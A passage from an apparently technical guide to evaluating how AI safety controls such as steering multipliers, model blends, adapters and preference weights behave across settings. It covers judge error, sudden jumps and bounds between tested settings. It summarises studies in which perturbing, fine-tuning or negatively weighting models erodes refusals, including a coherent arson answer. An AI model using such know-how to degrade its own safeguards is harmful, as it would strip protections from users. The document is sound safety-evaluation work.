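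*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the type of harm, and was often close to chance. An automatic judge had already flagged the responses as harmful, but human labellers agreed on only 1,437 (22%). This sample is harder to judge than the responses from an ordinary sweep, because it left out those the first judge had called safe and included attacks that make thousands of attempts and keep the ones a judge flags. But it shows how badly a judge can do on the unusual text that attacks produce, and strong steering also produces unusual text.

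Random inconsistency in the judge is a smaller problem. When Kaplan had the same 600 replies scored twice, 98.5% got the same label both times. Scoring every reply twice would measure the judge's consistency but not its accuracy.

The remedy is to have people label some responses at each setting, without knowing which setting produced them, and to correct each measured rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

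In the example, the corrected rate is (26.25 − 15) / 75 = 15%, which matches the true rate. An evaluator who can't get labels at every setting should get them at the settings on either side of a suspected reversal. Detecting a change in the false positive rate from 5% to 15% takes about 137 harmless responses at each of those two settings.

The correction is only as good as those labels. Feng and colleagues account for the resulting uncertainty when testing whether a failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge's TPR of 90% and FPR of 5% come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses with human labels. A true rate of 10% would give a measured rate of 13.5%. But to pass at the 5% significance level with 10,000 judge labels, the measured rate must be below 10.2%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 6%. Nearly all of this margin comes from uncertainty about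 the FPR, so more human labels would reduce it, but even a million judge labels would hardly do so. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small human-labelled set with a large judge-labelled one.

#### One deterministic answer per prompt

Some evaluators remove randomness by making the model always choose its most probable next token. Peng and colleagues did this on 80 prompts at each blend. A sweep run this way takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it does not measure the safe-response rate that users experience when the software samples responses at random.

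Suppose one step up in the steering control lowers the chance of a safe response from 95% to 60% on 60 of 100 prompts and raises it from 45% to 55% on the other 40. The average chance falls from 75% to 58%. But if the deterministic answer is always the likelier of the two outcomes, the measured rate of safe responses rises from 60% to 100%. An evaluator who tested only deterministic answers would report an improvement, even though users would get fewer safe responses.

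Deterministic scoring can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random changes to models' parameters. When they scored generated answers as right or wrong, performance stayed flat and then collapsed, but scores based on the answers' probabilities changed smoothly.

Deterministic decoding does not remove all the noise. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models, five times at each of four temperatures (higher temperatures make token choice more random). Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts got different labels on different runs, partly because of small numerical differences in the hardware and partly because of the judge. At the highest temperature, 13% to 24% did.

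Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature. The evaluator should sample at the temperature that operators will use and average several answers per prompt. Larsen found that at temperature 1.0, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the label from repeated sampling for 90% of prompts, and three answers matched it for about 95%.

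## Can safety change suddenly between two tested settings?

Safety can change sharply between two tested settings, and with some controls the safe-response rate can jump at a single point. The clearest examples come from experiments in which researchers changed a model's parameters a little at a time.

### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues did this with chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They picked a random direction $d$ in the space of parameters and measured the attack success rate of the altered model:

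$$f(\alpha) = \mathrm{ASR}(\theta + \alpha d)$$

They scaled the direction layer by layer, so that $\alpha = 0.1$ changes each layer by a tenth of its own size. Each sweep had 20 steps, with 80 harmful requests at each.

Attack success barely changed close to the original model, but further out it rose so steeply that Peng and colleagues compare it to a step function. They call the flat region a safety basin and found one in all four models. A second scorer and a second set of requests gave a similar shape, so keyword-scoring errors alone can't explain it. However, with twenty steps between −0.5 and 0.5, each step is 0.05 wide, so a sweep like this can't show whether the rise spans a whole step or a hundredth of one.

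The altered models could become unsafe while remaining coherent. At $\alpha = -0.25$ along one random direction, Llama 2 solved an arithmetic problem correctly but also began a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. At $\alpha = 0.25$ it refused to write the tutorial. Its fluency broke down only when $|\alpha|$ exceeded about 0.4. Scores on three MMLU subjects changed more gradually than safety did, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which used the probabilities of answers instead of the answers themselves.

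Testing only the unaltered model reveals little about how close it is to the edge of its safety basin. On a larger set of 520 requests, all four unaltered models had attack success rates of 2.5% or less, but their basins differed in width and depth.

### The edge is closer in some directions

The controls operators use move a model's parameters in specific directions, not random ones. Blending moves them along the line between two finished models. Adding a steering vector at every position has the same effect as shifting one layer's bias parameters in a fixed direction. Evidence from random directions therefore shows that safety can change abruptly, but not where a given control will cause such a change.

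Peng and colleagues also interpolated between the Llama 2 base model and its chat version. The attack success rate was far lower at the chat end and stayed flat near it. An operator who moved the blend slightly away from the chat model would see no change at first, and might wrongly conclude that the next step was safe too.

Chen and colleagues compared several directions on Qwen2.5-7B. The basin was about as wide towards an official fine-tuned version of the model as it was in random directions. It was narrower and had a sharper edge towards a version trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Moving towards a version trained for only ten steps on harmful examples made safety collapse quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived. In the most damaging direction they found, every ability was gone at the smallest change they plotted.

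Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, found a similar asymmetry. Llama-2-7B stayed safe over a wide range along the line between its unaligned and aligned versions, but lost its safety after small moves towards a harmfully fine-tuned version. They explain this by arguing that harmful updates lie at right angles to the alignment line, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. This is doubtful because their random directions were also nearly at right angles to that line, with a similarity of 0.0085, and Peng and colleagues found wide basins in random directions.

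The edge can also move after testing if the model is fine-tuned. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned models on 3,000 harmless examples and measured the basin along 100 random directions. Their score, VISAGE, is 100 minus the attack success rate, averaged over the models altered along those directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 78.5 to 57.0 with randomly chosen examples and to 48.8 with the examples that produced the largest gradients. The attack success rate of the unaltered model rose from 2.1% to 12.7% and 18.4%, respectively. A developer who fine-tunes a model, even on harmless data, should repeat any search for sudden changes.

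### Peaks and barriers between two models

When researchers blend two networks, they often find that the blends in the middle do worse than either end. The loss barrier measures this:

$$\max_{0 \le w \le 1} \mathcal{L}(w) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathcal{L}(0)+\mathcal{L}(1)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(w)$ is the error of the blend in which the second network's share is $w$. If both networks have an error of 0.2 and the worst blend has an error of 0.9, the barrier is 0.7. A safety control with a high barrier would probably produce broken text at middle settings, and therefore a low safe-response rate.

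In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report the less expected result that accuracy rises slightly near each end of a blend between two networks before it drops towards the middle. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts, reordered the neurons of one network in each pair to match the other, and tested 25 evenly spaced blends for each of 50 pairs. For networks 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way towards the partner raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points, from about 95%. Moving the same distance in a random direction did not change accuracy, and moving towards the partner without reordering the neurons lowered it slightly.

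A gain this small has no practical importance for a safety test, and an evaluator would need roughly 230,000 separate prompts at each of two settings to detect it. But the gain recurred across datasets and architectures, and it grew to about 1.5 points when the researchers deleted 95% of the networks' parameters. A curve that rises, falls, rises and falls again is therefore a normal result of blending such networks, and an evaluator has no reason to assume that a blend is monotone without testing it.

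Safety can also peak near an existing model. Peng and colleagues found that slightly altered versions of Vicuna resisted harmful requests better than Vicuna itself when the system prompt was removed. Slightly altered versions of Llama 2 also resisted jailbreak prompts written for Llama 2 better than the original did, but the test used only six prompts, four of which worked on the original.

#### Averages can hide a collapse or a switch

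*Task arithmetic* blends several fine-tuned models by adding their changes, multiplied by a common coefficient, to one base model. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) reports a sweep of that coefficient for image classifiers on eight tasks. On SUN397, which asks for the type of scene in a photograph, accuracy fell from 68% at a coefficient of 0.2 to 63% at 0.3 and about 28% at 0.5. Over the same range, accuracy at reading house numbers rose by 6 points. As with categories of harm, an average over all the tasks would understate the loss on SUN397.

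Blends of language models that share a starting point usually behave better. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, blended the Instruct version of Qwen3-4B, which answers directly, with the Thinking version, which reasons at length first. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose smoothly with the share of the Thinking model, and they recommend the blend as a predictable control. But their figures for how often the model actually used a thinking stage look quite different:

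| Share of the Thinking model | Average accuracy | Replies with a thinking stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 100% |

The model switches from never thinking to always thinking within 0.4 of the range, and most of the switch could happen within a much narrower part of it. These results don't measure safety, but Kaplan's fine-tuned model, described earlier, was 30 points worse with its reasoning turned off, so a blend that switches reasoning on or off could plausibly change safety just as abruptly.

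### Evidence of smooth change

Other controls have had gradual effects. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) steered three image-and-text models along a refusal direction and found that abstention typically rose smoothly and monotonically with the multiplier. Moderate steering raised abstention substantially without severely degrading the text.

The evidence is weaker for fine-tuned adapters, which are small add-ons with an adjustable effect. *LARA* (2026) scaled its adapters from 0 to 1 and found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, moved steadily from the base model's value to the trained model's. But perplexity is based on token probabilities, so it can change smoothly even when the model's answers change abruptly.

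The best-known claim of a sudden switch in fine-tuned models concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a sudden change in the model's internal representations accompanied the onset of this misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) could not reproduce a change that consistently predicted the onset, and traced some of the apparent speed of recovery to the length of the training responses. Both results concern changes during training, so they don't show what happens when an operator raises a finished adapter's scale from 0.4 to 0.5.

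### Which controls can truly jump

Suppose the control is a multiplier or a blend, the network is an ordinary one without expert routing, and the software samples tokens from the full softmax distribution. The safe-response rate on a given request is then

$$f(\alpha) = \sum_y P_\alpha(y)\, s(y)$$

where $s(y)$ is 1 if response $y$ is safe and coherent and 0 if not. Each layer is a continuous function of its inputs and parameters, so each token's probability changes continuously with $\alpha$. The probability of a whole response is a product of token probabilities, and a length limit makes the number of possible responses finite. The rate is therefore a finite sum of continuous functions and can't jump.

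The change can still be very steep. If the score for "Sorry" rises by 200 points relative to "Sure" for each unit of the multiplier, the chance of opening with "Sorry" instead of "Sure" can rise from 12% to 88% as the multiplier increases by only 0.02. An evaluator who tests at intervals of 0.1 could not tell this from a true jump.

Several common features remove the guarantee of continuity:

| Feature | Why the rate can jump |
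|---|---|
| Deterministic decoding | The most probable token changes when two scores cross, and the rest of the reply changes with it |
| A cut-off on unlikely tokens | A token that crosses the cut-off gains or loses all its probability at once |
| Expert routing | A token goes to a different part of the network when two routing scores cross |
| Choice from a list of finished models | The selected model changes at a particular setting |
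| Settings written as text | "80%" and "81%" are separate prompts with nothing between them |

Expert routing occurs in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Suppose the router uses the top two and mixes their outputs by softmax. If one expert scores 2 and two others tie at 1, the router uses only one of the tied experts, which contributes 27% of the layer's output. When a tiny change in the setting breaks the tie the other way, that 27% comes from a different expert.

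With 80 requests and one deterministic answer to each, a switch on one request moves the overall measured rate by only 1.25 points, so the curve must change in steps. A large jump in the overall rate requires many requests to switch at nearly the same setting.

A selection step can cause a sudden change between two tested settings. *SLIM* (2026) chooses how to merge several specialised models, one of them trained for safety, by maximising a score in which safety has an adjustable weight. For Llama-3.1-8B, when the weight is 1, the best recipe on a fixed list combines an instruction model with the safety model. When the weight drops below about 0.88, the best recipe no longer includes the safety model. A version that can choose any proportions reduces the safety model's share more gradually, from 30% at a weight of 1 to 13% at 0.75 and 0% at 0.5. These are calculated recipes, not measurements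 of the merged models' behaviour, but they show how a small change in a continuous setting can switch the selection to a different merged model.

When a setting is written as text, the way the tokenizer splits numbers can cause a sudden change in output. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, prompted models with a bare integer and measured how much the output changed from one integer to the next. The output of the Pythia models changed sharply between 2020 and 2021. Their tokenizers encode numbers just below 2021 as one token and 2021 as two. Models with more regular tokenizers showed no such break. The response to a percentage in a safety prompt could change just as suddenly between 9% and 10%, or between 99% and 100%.

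### How far safety can fall between two tests

If an evaluator knows how steep the curve can be, two measurements limit what can happen between them. Suppose the rate changes by at most $L$ per unit of the control, and that it equals $a$ at one setting and $b$ at another setting $h$ higher. At a distance $x$ above the first setting, the rate is at least $a - Lx$ and at least $b - L(h-x)$. The first limit falls with $x$ and the second rises, so the worst case is where they meet:

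$$\text{lowest possible rate} = \frac{a+b-Lh}{2}$$

With rates of 80% and 88%, settings 0.25 apart and $L = 2$ (at most 2 points of safety per 0.01 of the control), this gives

$$\frac{0.80+0.88-2\times 0.25}{2} = 0.59$$

The rate could therefore fall by 21 points and recover without either test showing a problem. It would be lowest at 0.105 above the first setting. To guarantee a rate of at least 75% throughout, the evaluator would have to space the settings no more than 0.09 apart.

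Measured rates also have errors, so the evaluator should put lower confidence limits into the formula. With 1,000 responses at each setting, the limits are about 77.5% and 86.0%, which lowers the guaranteed minimum from 59% to 57%.

The bound limits how far the rate can dip between two tested settings, but it can't prove that the curve is monotone. The lowest rate it allows is below $a$ unless the measured rise is the steepest that $L$ permits.

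A spacing of 0.25 is realistic. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) scales its adapters to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. It picks the largest scale for which the upper confidence limit on the regression rate is at most 10% both at that scale and at every smaller tested scale. This is a sensible guard against choosing a good setting just above a bad one. But if $L$ were 2, the rate could be 10% at two neighbouring scales and still reach 35% halfway between them.

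### Where to get a value for L

Using the steepest slope between neighbouring tested settings to estimate $L$ nearly always underestimates it, because the slope between two settings is an average of the slopes along the way, and the steepest of those is at least as steep as the average.

Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B on coding problems show the effect. They list the model's score as they moved its parameters further in a random direction, in units of one thousandth:

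| Distance moved | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Testing only 0, 2, 4 and 6 gives a steepest slope of 0.37 per thousandth. Testing every whole number gives 0.45, and testing every multiple of 0.5 gives 0.68. There is no evidence that the steepest slope would stop increasing with even finer spacing.

Using a measured slope as $L$ can also make the argument circular. In the earlier example, the rate rises by 8 points over 0.25, a slope of 0.32. With $L = 0.32$, the formula gives a lowest possible rate of exactly 80%, but it rules out a dip only because the evaluator has assumed a straight line between the two settings. When settings are close together, noise can instead make the measured slope too large. A chance difference of 2 points between settings 0.01 apart gives a slope of 2.

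Token probabilities offer some help. Arnold and colleagues note that, for neighbouring settings, their measures of change reduce to the Fisher information $I(\alpha)$, a standard measure of how quickly a distribution changes. It also limits the slope of any rate computed from the responses:

$$|f'(\alpha)| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{I(\alpha)}$$

If $I$ is 16 at some setting, the slope there is at most 2. This is an upper limit, unlike a slope taken from two tests. The limit can be loose for a long reply because $I$ adds up over the tokens, and it applies only at the setting where the evaluator computed it.

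#### Randomising the control

An operator can instead force the curve to have a known $L$. Chen and colleagues apply a theorem about random smoothing to parameters. If one adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, any average outcome between 0 and 1 changes by at most

$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

per unit of distance, however jagged the original curve. The same theorem applies to a single numerical control. For each request, the software would draw the actual setting from a normal distribution centred on the one the operator chose. With $\sigma = 0.05$, $L$ is about 8, and tests every 0.02 with rates of 80% and 88% would guarantee at least 76% between them.

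A stronger version of the theorem gives better limits when the rate is high. If the averaged rate is 90% at one setting, the simple version guarantees 70% at a setting 0.025 away, while the stronger one guarantees 78%.

The guarantee covers the average over the random draws. About 2% of requests would run at a setting at least 0.1 below the chosen one, and some of those might fall in a dip. The control must also accept the values the noise produces, including some just outside its usual range.

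### Narrowing down a jump

Once a coarse sweep shows a large change, the evaluator can find its location by halving. The procedure is to take the interval with the largest change, test its midpoint, keep the half with the larger change and repeat. Six halvings shrink an interval of 0.1 to

$$\frac{0.1}{2^6} \approx 0.0016$$

In the made-up response curve from the opening section, the safe-response rate was 73% at 0.70 and 88% at 0.80. Suppose the midpoint, 0.75, gives 86%. Most of the rise is then in the lower half, so the evaluator tests 0.725 and gets 85%. The next midpoint, 0.7125, gives 74%. After three tests, the evaluator has located 11 points of the 15-point rise between 0.7125 and 0.725.

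Halving the interval between the two settings repeatedly, and measuring the change across it each time, distinguishes a jump from an ordinary slope. If the 15-point rise were spread evenly, the change would halve each time, to 7.5 points, then 3.8, and 0.2 after six halvings. If there is a jump, the change stays large across the half that contains it.

Numerical precision also limits how finely a control can be set. If the software stores a multiplier in the common 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart. Halving the interval between tested settings below that would test the same setting twice.

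#### What noise costs

At each step, the evaluator has to decide whether the midpoint's rate is closer to that of the lower or the upper end. Suppose the true jump is 10 points, the rates are near 80%, and each setting gets its own independent responses. The measured midpoint should then be 5 points to one side of halfway, and chance can push it across. Treating the steps as independent gives these approximate figures:

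| Responses per setting | Wrong turn at one step | All six steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 37% |
| 200 | 7% | 63% |
| 400 | 2% | 88% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | over 99% |

To have a 95% chance of getting all six halving steps right, the evaluator needs about 550 responses per setting, or 3,300 for the six midpoints. Locating a 5-point jump takes four times as many. A uniform sweep of the whole range in steps of 0.0016 would take far more responses than halving, over 350,000 at 550 per setting.

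Simple halving cannot recover from a wrong test result, because the evaluator never returns to the discarded half. A more error-tolerant version gives every small interval a probability of containing the jump and updates all the probabilities after each test. If a test identifies the correct half 85% of the time, the half it indicates gets a probability of 85% and the other gets 15%. The evaluator runs the next test at the setting that has equal total probability on each side. If several later results contradict the earlier ones, the search can return to a half that it had nearly ruled out.

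As with a suspected reversal, the evaluator should confirm the change in the starting interval with fresh prompts before spending six rounds on it.

#### Dips that leave no trace at the ends

Halving finds jumps but can miss a narrow dip, because the rates on either side of the dip may be equal. The between-settings bound suggests a better rule for finding dips, which is to test next inside the interval where safety could fall furthest. Suppose two intervals are each 0.1 wide, with $L = 2$. The rate rises from 70% to 85% across the first and is 70% at both ends of the second. The lowest possible rate is 67.5% in the first interval and 60% in the second, so the bound-based rule would test the second next. Halving by largest change would test the first, because its endpoint rates differ more.

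A cautious evaluator can split the remaining tests between the two rules. Underestimating $L$ does less harm when choosing tests than in a guarantee, because it affects only the choice of which setting to test next.

### Other ways to search

Change-point methods locate where a sequence of results shifts. Arnold and colleagues apply one to the text a model generates. For each point midway between two tested settings, they pool the output distributions of a few settings on either side and calculate a score for how easily an ideal classifier could tell the two groups apart. A local peak in the score marks a likely change. With the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", the score peaked clearly around 42 for instruction-tuned models, but it stayed flat for base models.

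This method can find changes that nobody thought to label, such as a switch from refusals to evasive answers. One of the measures Arnold and colleagues use, total variation distance, is an upper bound on how much any rate computed from the text, including the safe-response rate, can differ between the two groups. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean that safety changed, because a model can change its wording completely and remain equally safe. The method needs access to token probabilities, and Arnold and colleagues used 10,280 short outputs per setting in their main examples. It also can't detect a dip that lies entirely between two settings on its grid.

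A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates a whole curve from a few noisy points and gives the uncertainty at every untested setting. The evaluator then tests where the uncertainty is largest. How quickly uncertainty grows between tests depends on the length scale, the assumed distance over which the curve varies. Suppose rates typically vary by 10 points around their average, and the evaluator has measured two settings 0.1 apart with negligible error. The standard deviation halfway between them is 1.7 points with a length scale of 0.1 and 9.4 points with a length scale of 0.03. The length scale therefore serves much the same purpose as $L$, and data from a coarse grid can make the length scale look longer than it is.

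The evaluator can build monotonicity into the model by requiring that the slope is never negative. Between two tested settings with rates of 80% and 88%, the estimate must then stay within that range, whatever the length scale. This makes good use of scarce data if the evaluator already has strong grounds for believing the control is monotone. Like isotonic regression, the restricted model can't show a reversal, so the evaluator should first fit the curve without the restriction.

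Level-set estimation suits an operator who only needs to know which settings reach a target, such as a safe-response rate of 80%. The evaluator puts a confidence band around the estimated curve and sorts the settings into those clearly above the target, those clearly below it and those still undecided. If the bands are 70% to 76% at a setting of 0.3, 77% to 84% at 0.4 and 83% to 89% at 0.5, the evaluator collects the next responses at 0.4, because only that band includes 80%. This avoids using responses to measure dips that stay well above the target. The method doesn't require a monotone curve, so it can identify two separate ranges of acceptable settings, but it can miss a narrow gap between them if the band is based on too long a length scale.

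## What can be said about settings outside the trained range?

An evaluator can say very little about an untested setting outside the trained range. In published experiments, small steps past the top of the range often brought further gains, but larger ones could reverse those gains or make the text incoherent. A curve fitted to results inside the range can't reliably predict where this happens.

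### Where the trained range ends

The conditioning range of a blend, whether of parameters or of output probabilities, runs from 0 to 1, but the formula can also be applied to larger numbers. In the opening section's example, a parameter equals 0.30 in the helpful model and 0.10 in the harmless one. At a setting of 1.2, it becomes −0.2 × 0.30 + 1.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, which is outside the interval from 0.10 to 0.30.

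A model steered with a vector was trained only at a multiplier of zero. A multiplier of 1 still has a natural meaning if the vector is a difference of averages. In the earlier example, malicious prompts averaged (1, 2), safe ones averaged (3, 1), and the vector was (2, −1). A multiplier of 1 moves the malicious average exactly onto the safe one, while a multiplier of 3 moves it to (7, −1), far past both. But a prompt that starts at the safe average overshoots at any positive multiplier. At very large multipliers, the output stops depending on the prompt.

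Some methods give the model a target score in the prompt instead of a weight. Lee and colleagues point out that two of these, SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context, assume that the range of each reward is known. If the harmlessness scores in the training data ran from −4 to 3, a request for 5 makes the model extrapolate. A request for 3 on both harmlessness and helpfulness might do the same, because the data may contain no response that scored that high on both.

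A valid combination of preference weights can still be far from any used in training. Suppose a developer trains a model on three objectives and draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (5, 5, 5), which favours even splits. A safety weight above 0.8 then comes up about once in 22,000 draws, and one above 0.9 about once in 15 million, so training almost certainly never included a request for 90% safety.

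There can also be gaps in the middle of the trained range. If the developer trains only on single objectives and even splits between two, the trained settings are the corners of the triangle and the midpoints of its edges. An equal three-way split lies inside the triangle, and reaching it from the nearest trained setting requires moving a third of the total weight. An evaluator should therefore ask for a record of the weights used in training and count how many fell close to each setting of interest.

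### Going past the aligned model

Most of the evidence on extrapolation comes from pairs consisting of a reference model and an aligned model that developers trained from it. One can mix their token scores $h$ with a setting $\lambda$:

$$\text{softmax}\big[\lambda\, h_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{reference}}\big]$$

The reference model corresponds to $\lambda = 0$ and the aligned model to $\lambda = 1$. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a setting of $\lambda$ approximates training with a penalty strength of $\beta/\lambda$ instead of $\beta$. A setting of 2 therefore approximates training with half the penalty.

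This gives extrapolation some theoretical support. If the aligned model is perfectly trained and the mixture is exact, the slope of the average training reward with respect to $\lambda$ is the reward's variance divided by $\beta$, which is never negative. The average reward therefore keeps rising past $\lambda = 1$, but the quality of the text may not. Liu and colleagues tested this with a toy reward for summaries of a certain length. As $\lambda$ rose, the summaries scored higher on the reward but got worse.

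A made-up example shows how text can break down. The reference model opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 20% of the time, "Sure" almost 80% of the time and a garbled token 0.01% of the time. In the aligned model, these rates are 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%.

| $\lambda$ | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Garbled token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 0.5% |
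| 3 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 83% | under 0.1% | 17% |
| 10 | 1% | under 0.1% | 99% |

Alignment training made "Sorry" three times as likely and the garbled token ten times as likely. Each further unit of $\lambda$ multiplies their likelihoods by the same factors again, so the garbled token eventually becomes more likely than "Sorry". At $\lambda = 1$ it appears once in a thousand replies, so an evaluator could easily miss it.

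Liu and colleagues saw real models become incoherent at high settings. They asked Zephyr-7b how to make a fake credit card. The reference model gave instructions, and the aligned model advised strongly against it. At $\lambda = 10$ the model still refused, but its words ran together. In another task, a model had to rewrite arguments for and against a proposal in natural prose without adding anything. It did this well at a setting of 2, but at 5 it copied the arguments verbatim and inserted stray characters.

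Their summarisation experiment was more encouraging. They compared mixtures at settings up to 10 with models retrained at the corresponding penalties, using another language model as the judge. The two generally agreed well, even above 1, and some settings above 1 beat the original aligned model. But the agreement only shows that mixing is a good substitute for retraining with a weaker penalty, and a mixture that closely matches an unsafe retrained model will also be unsafe.

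#### The peak depends on the model and the measure

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built the aligned model into the reference model as one extra trainable layer and mixed the scores computed with and without it. They trained the layer on data about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a baseline, gave these win rates:

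| Model | $\lambda = 0$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.0% | 6.9% | 11.0% | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 29.8% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.8% | 7.0% | 14.8% | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 30.5% | 45.1% | 50.8% | 50.3% |

All four models improve as the setting increases from 1 to 1.5. From 1.5 to 2, the Llama models keep improving, while the Qwen models level off or get slightly worse. Results up to 1 would not have revealed this difference, because every curve rises steadily in that range.

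By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B's score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 6.70 out of 10 at $\lambda = 1$ to 5.94 at 1.5 and 5.58 at 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that contained only single-turn exchanges. An evaluator who tested only opening requests would have approved a setting that made longer conversations worse.

They also trained small models to imitate extrapolated mixtures for mathematics. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the aligned model's accuracy was 37.5%. Accuracy was 41.25% at a setting of 1.5, 31.25% at 5 and 29.58% at 10, where it was about the same as the reference model's 30%. The gain at 1.5 is roughly one extra problem, so it may be chance. The losses at 5 and 10 are larger and fit the broader pattern. None of these figures measures how often responses are safe, and safety could peak at a lower or higher setting than preference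 scores or mathematics accuracy.

#### Extrapolating the parameters

One can also extend the line between the two models' parameters:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{reference}})$$

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* on twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. All twelve improved by 0.3 to 4.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, another benchmark that uses a judge model, with scores corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The researchers took small steps, with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5, and used a separate reward model to choose the best value for each model. The result shows that a good setting often exists just past the aligned model, but it doesn't show that every setting there is good.

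In further experiments, the reward rose to a peak as $\alpha$ increased, and the best step varied with the amount of training data. For one model, even a very small step made answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. Zheng and colleagues suspect the model had learned to favour length as a shortcut and that extrapolation amplified this. A safety control might amplify a tendency to refuse in the same way.

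The justification for the method assumes that alignment rises steadily along the line from the reference model to the aligned one, so an evaluator can't use it as evidence that a control is monotone. The assumption seems to fail for some pairs. Extrapolation brought no improvement when neither model was trained from the other, and the result could collapse when the two came from different base models. When developers blend a helpful model with a harmless one, neither was usually trained from the other, because both were trained separately from a common start. The good results for aligned models paired with their own starting points may therefore not apply to such blends.

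#### Negative safety weights

Extrapolation in the other direction makes a model less safe than it is at its least safe trained setting. Shi and colleagues mixed the output probabilities of a model trained for helpfulness and one trained for safety, giving the safety model negative weights. The two weights sum to one, so when the safety weight is −1, the helpfulness weight is 2.

| Safety weight | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
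|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.26 | 7.28 |
| −1 | −11.96 | 7.45 |
| −2 | −13.47 | 8.59 |
| −3 | −13.78 | 8.68 |
| −4 | −14.88 | 7.49 |

Harmlessness fell at every step, as expected from a monotone control, while helpfulness rose and then dropped. The first step lowered harmlessness by 3.70, and a straight line through the first two points would give a score of −23.06 at the last setting, far below the actual −14.88.

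At a safety weight of −4, which is outside the trained range, mixing output probabilities still produced a coherent, dangerous answer to a question about arson. Blending the parameters with the same weights produced a single word over and over. The coherent failure is worse for an operator, so software that mixes output probabilities should reject negative safety weights.

### Asking for more than the data contains

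Game-playing and robot-control agents show more clearly why some models tolerate out-of-range requests. Developers can train an agent on recorded episodes to choose actions that match a requested total reward. At test time, they often request more than any recorded episode earned, hoping the agent will do better than its data.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared two such agents on simulated walking and running tasks. When the target was above the scores in the training data, Decision Transformer's performance mostly stayed about the same, while RvS, which uses a simpler network, often got much worse. On one running task with low-quality data, when the target was an expert's score of 100, Decision Transformer scored 34.5 and RvS scored −0.4.

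The researchers suspected that the difference came from how the target enters the network. Decision Transformer receives it as a separate token, which its attention layers can ignore. RvS receives the target and the current state together as one input. To test this, they changed Decision Transformer to combine the two as well, and its performance then dropped quickly for targets above those in the data.

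A percentage in a prompt is made of separate tokens, so a language model may be able to ignore "120% harmless" in the same way. Safety would then stay flat above 100%, which is monotone but useless to an operator who wanted more safety. But the architecture alone doesn't determine how a model responds to targets outside the trained range. RvS handled high targets well on two of three datasets for a walking task and failed on the third, which consisted mostly of poor episodes.

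Nguyen and colleagues also found a way to prevent this failure through training. They took the best 5% of episodes, raised the stated target to at least the highest reward in the data, and trained the agent to choose the same actions as before. They also made high-reward episodes more common in training. With both changes, RvS scored 40.4 on the running task, and its average over nine datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5. A safety control could be trained similarly, by including prompts such as "110% harmless" and rewarding the model for answering as it does at 100%.

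### Why a fitted curve gives no safety bound

The quadratic fitted earlier to the four trained settings of the made-up response curve matched them closely, but it predicts an impossible safe-response rate of 108% at a setting of 1.0. A logistic curve can't exceed 100% and predicts about 90%, but the true rate is 79%. A logistic curve that rises inside the trained range also rises outside it, so it can never predict a fall there.

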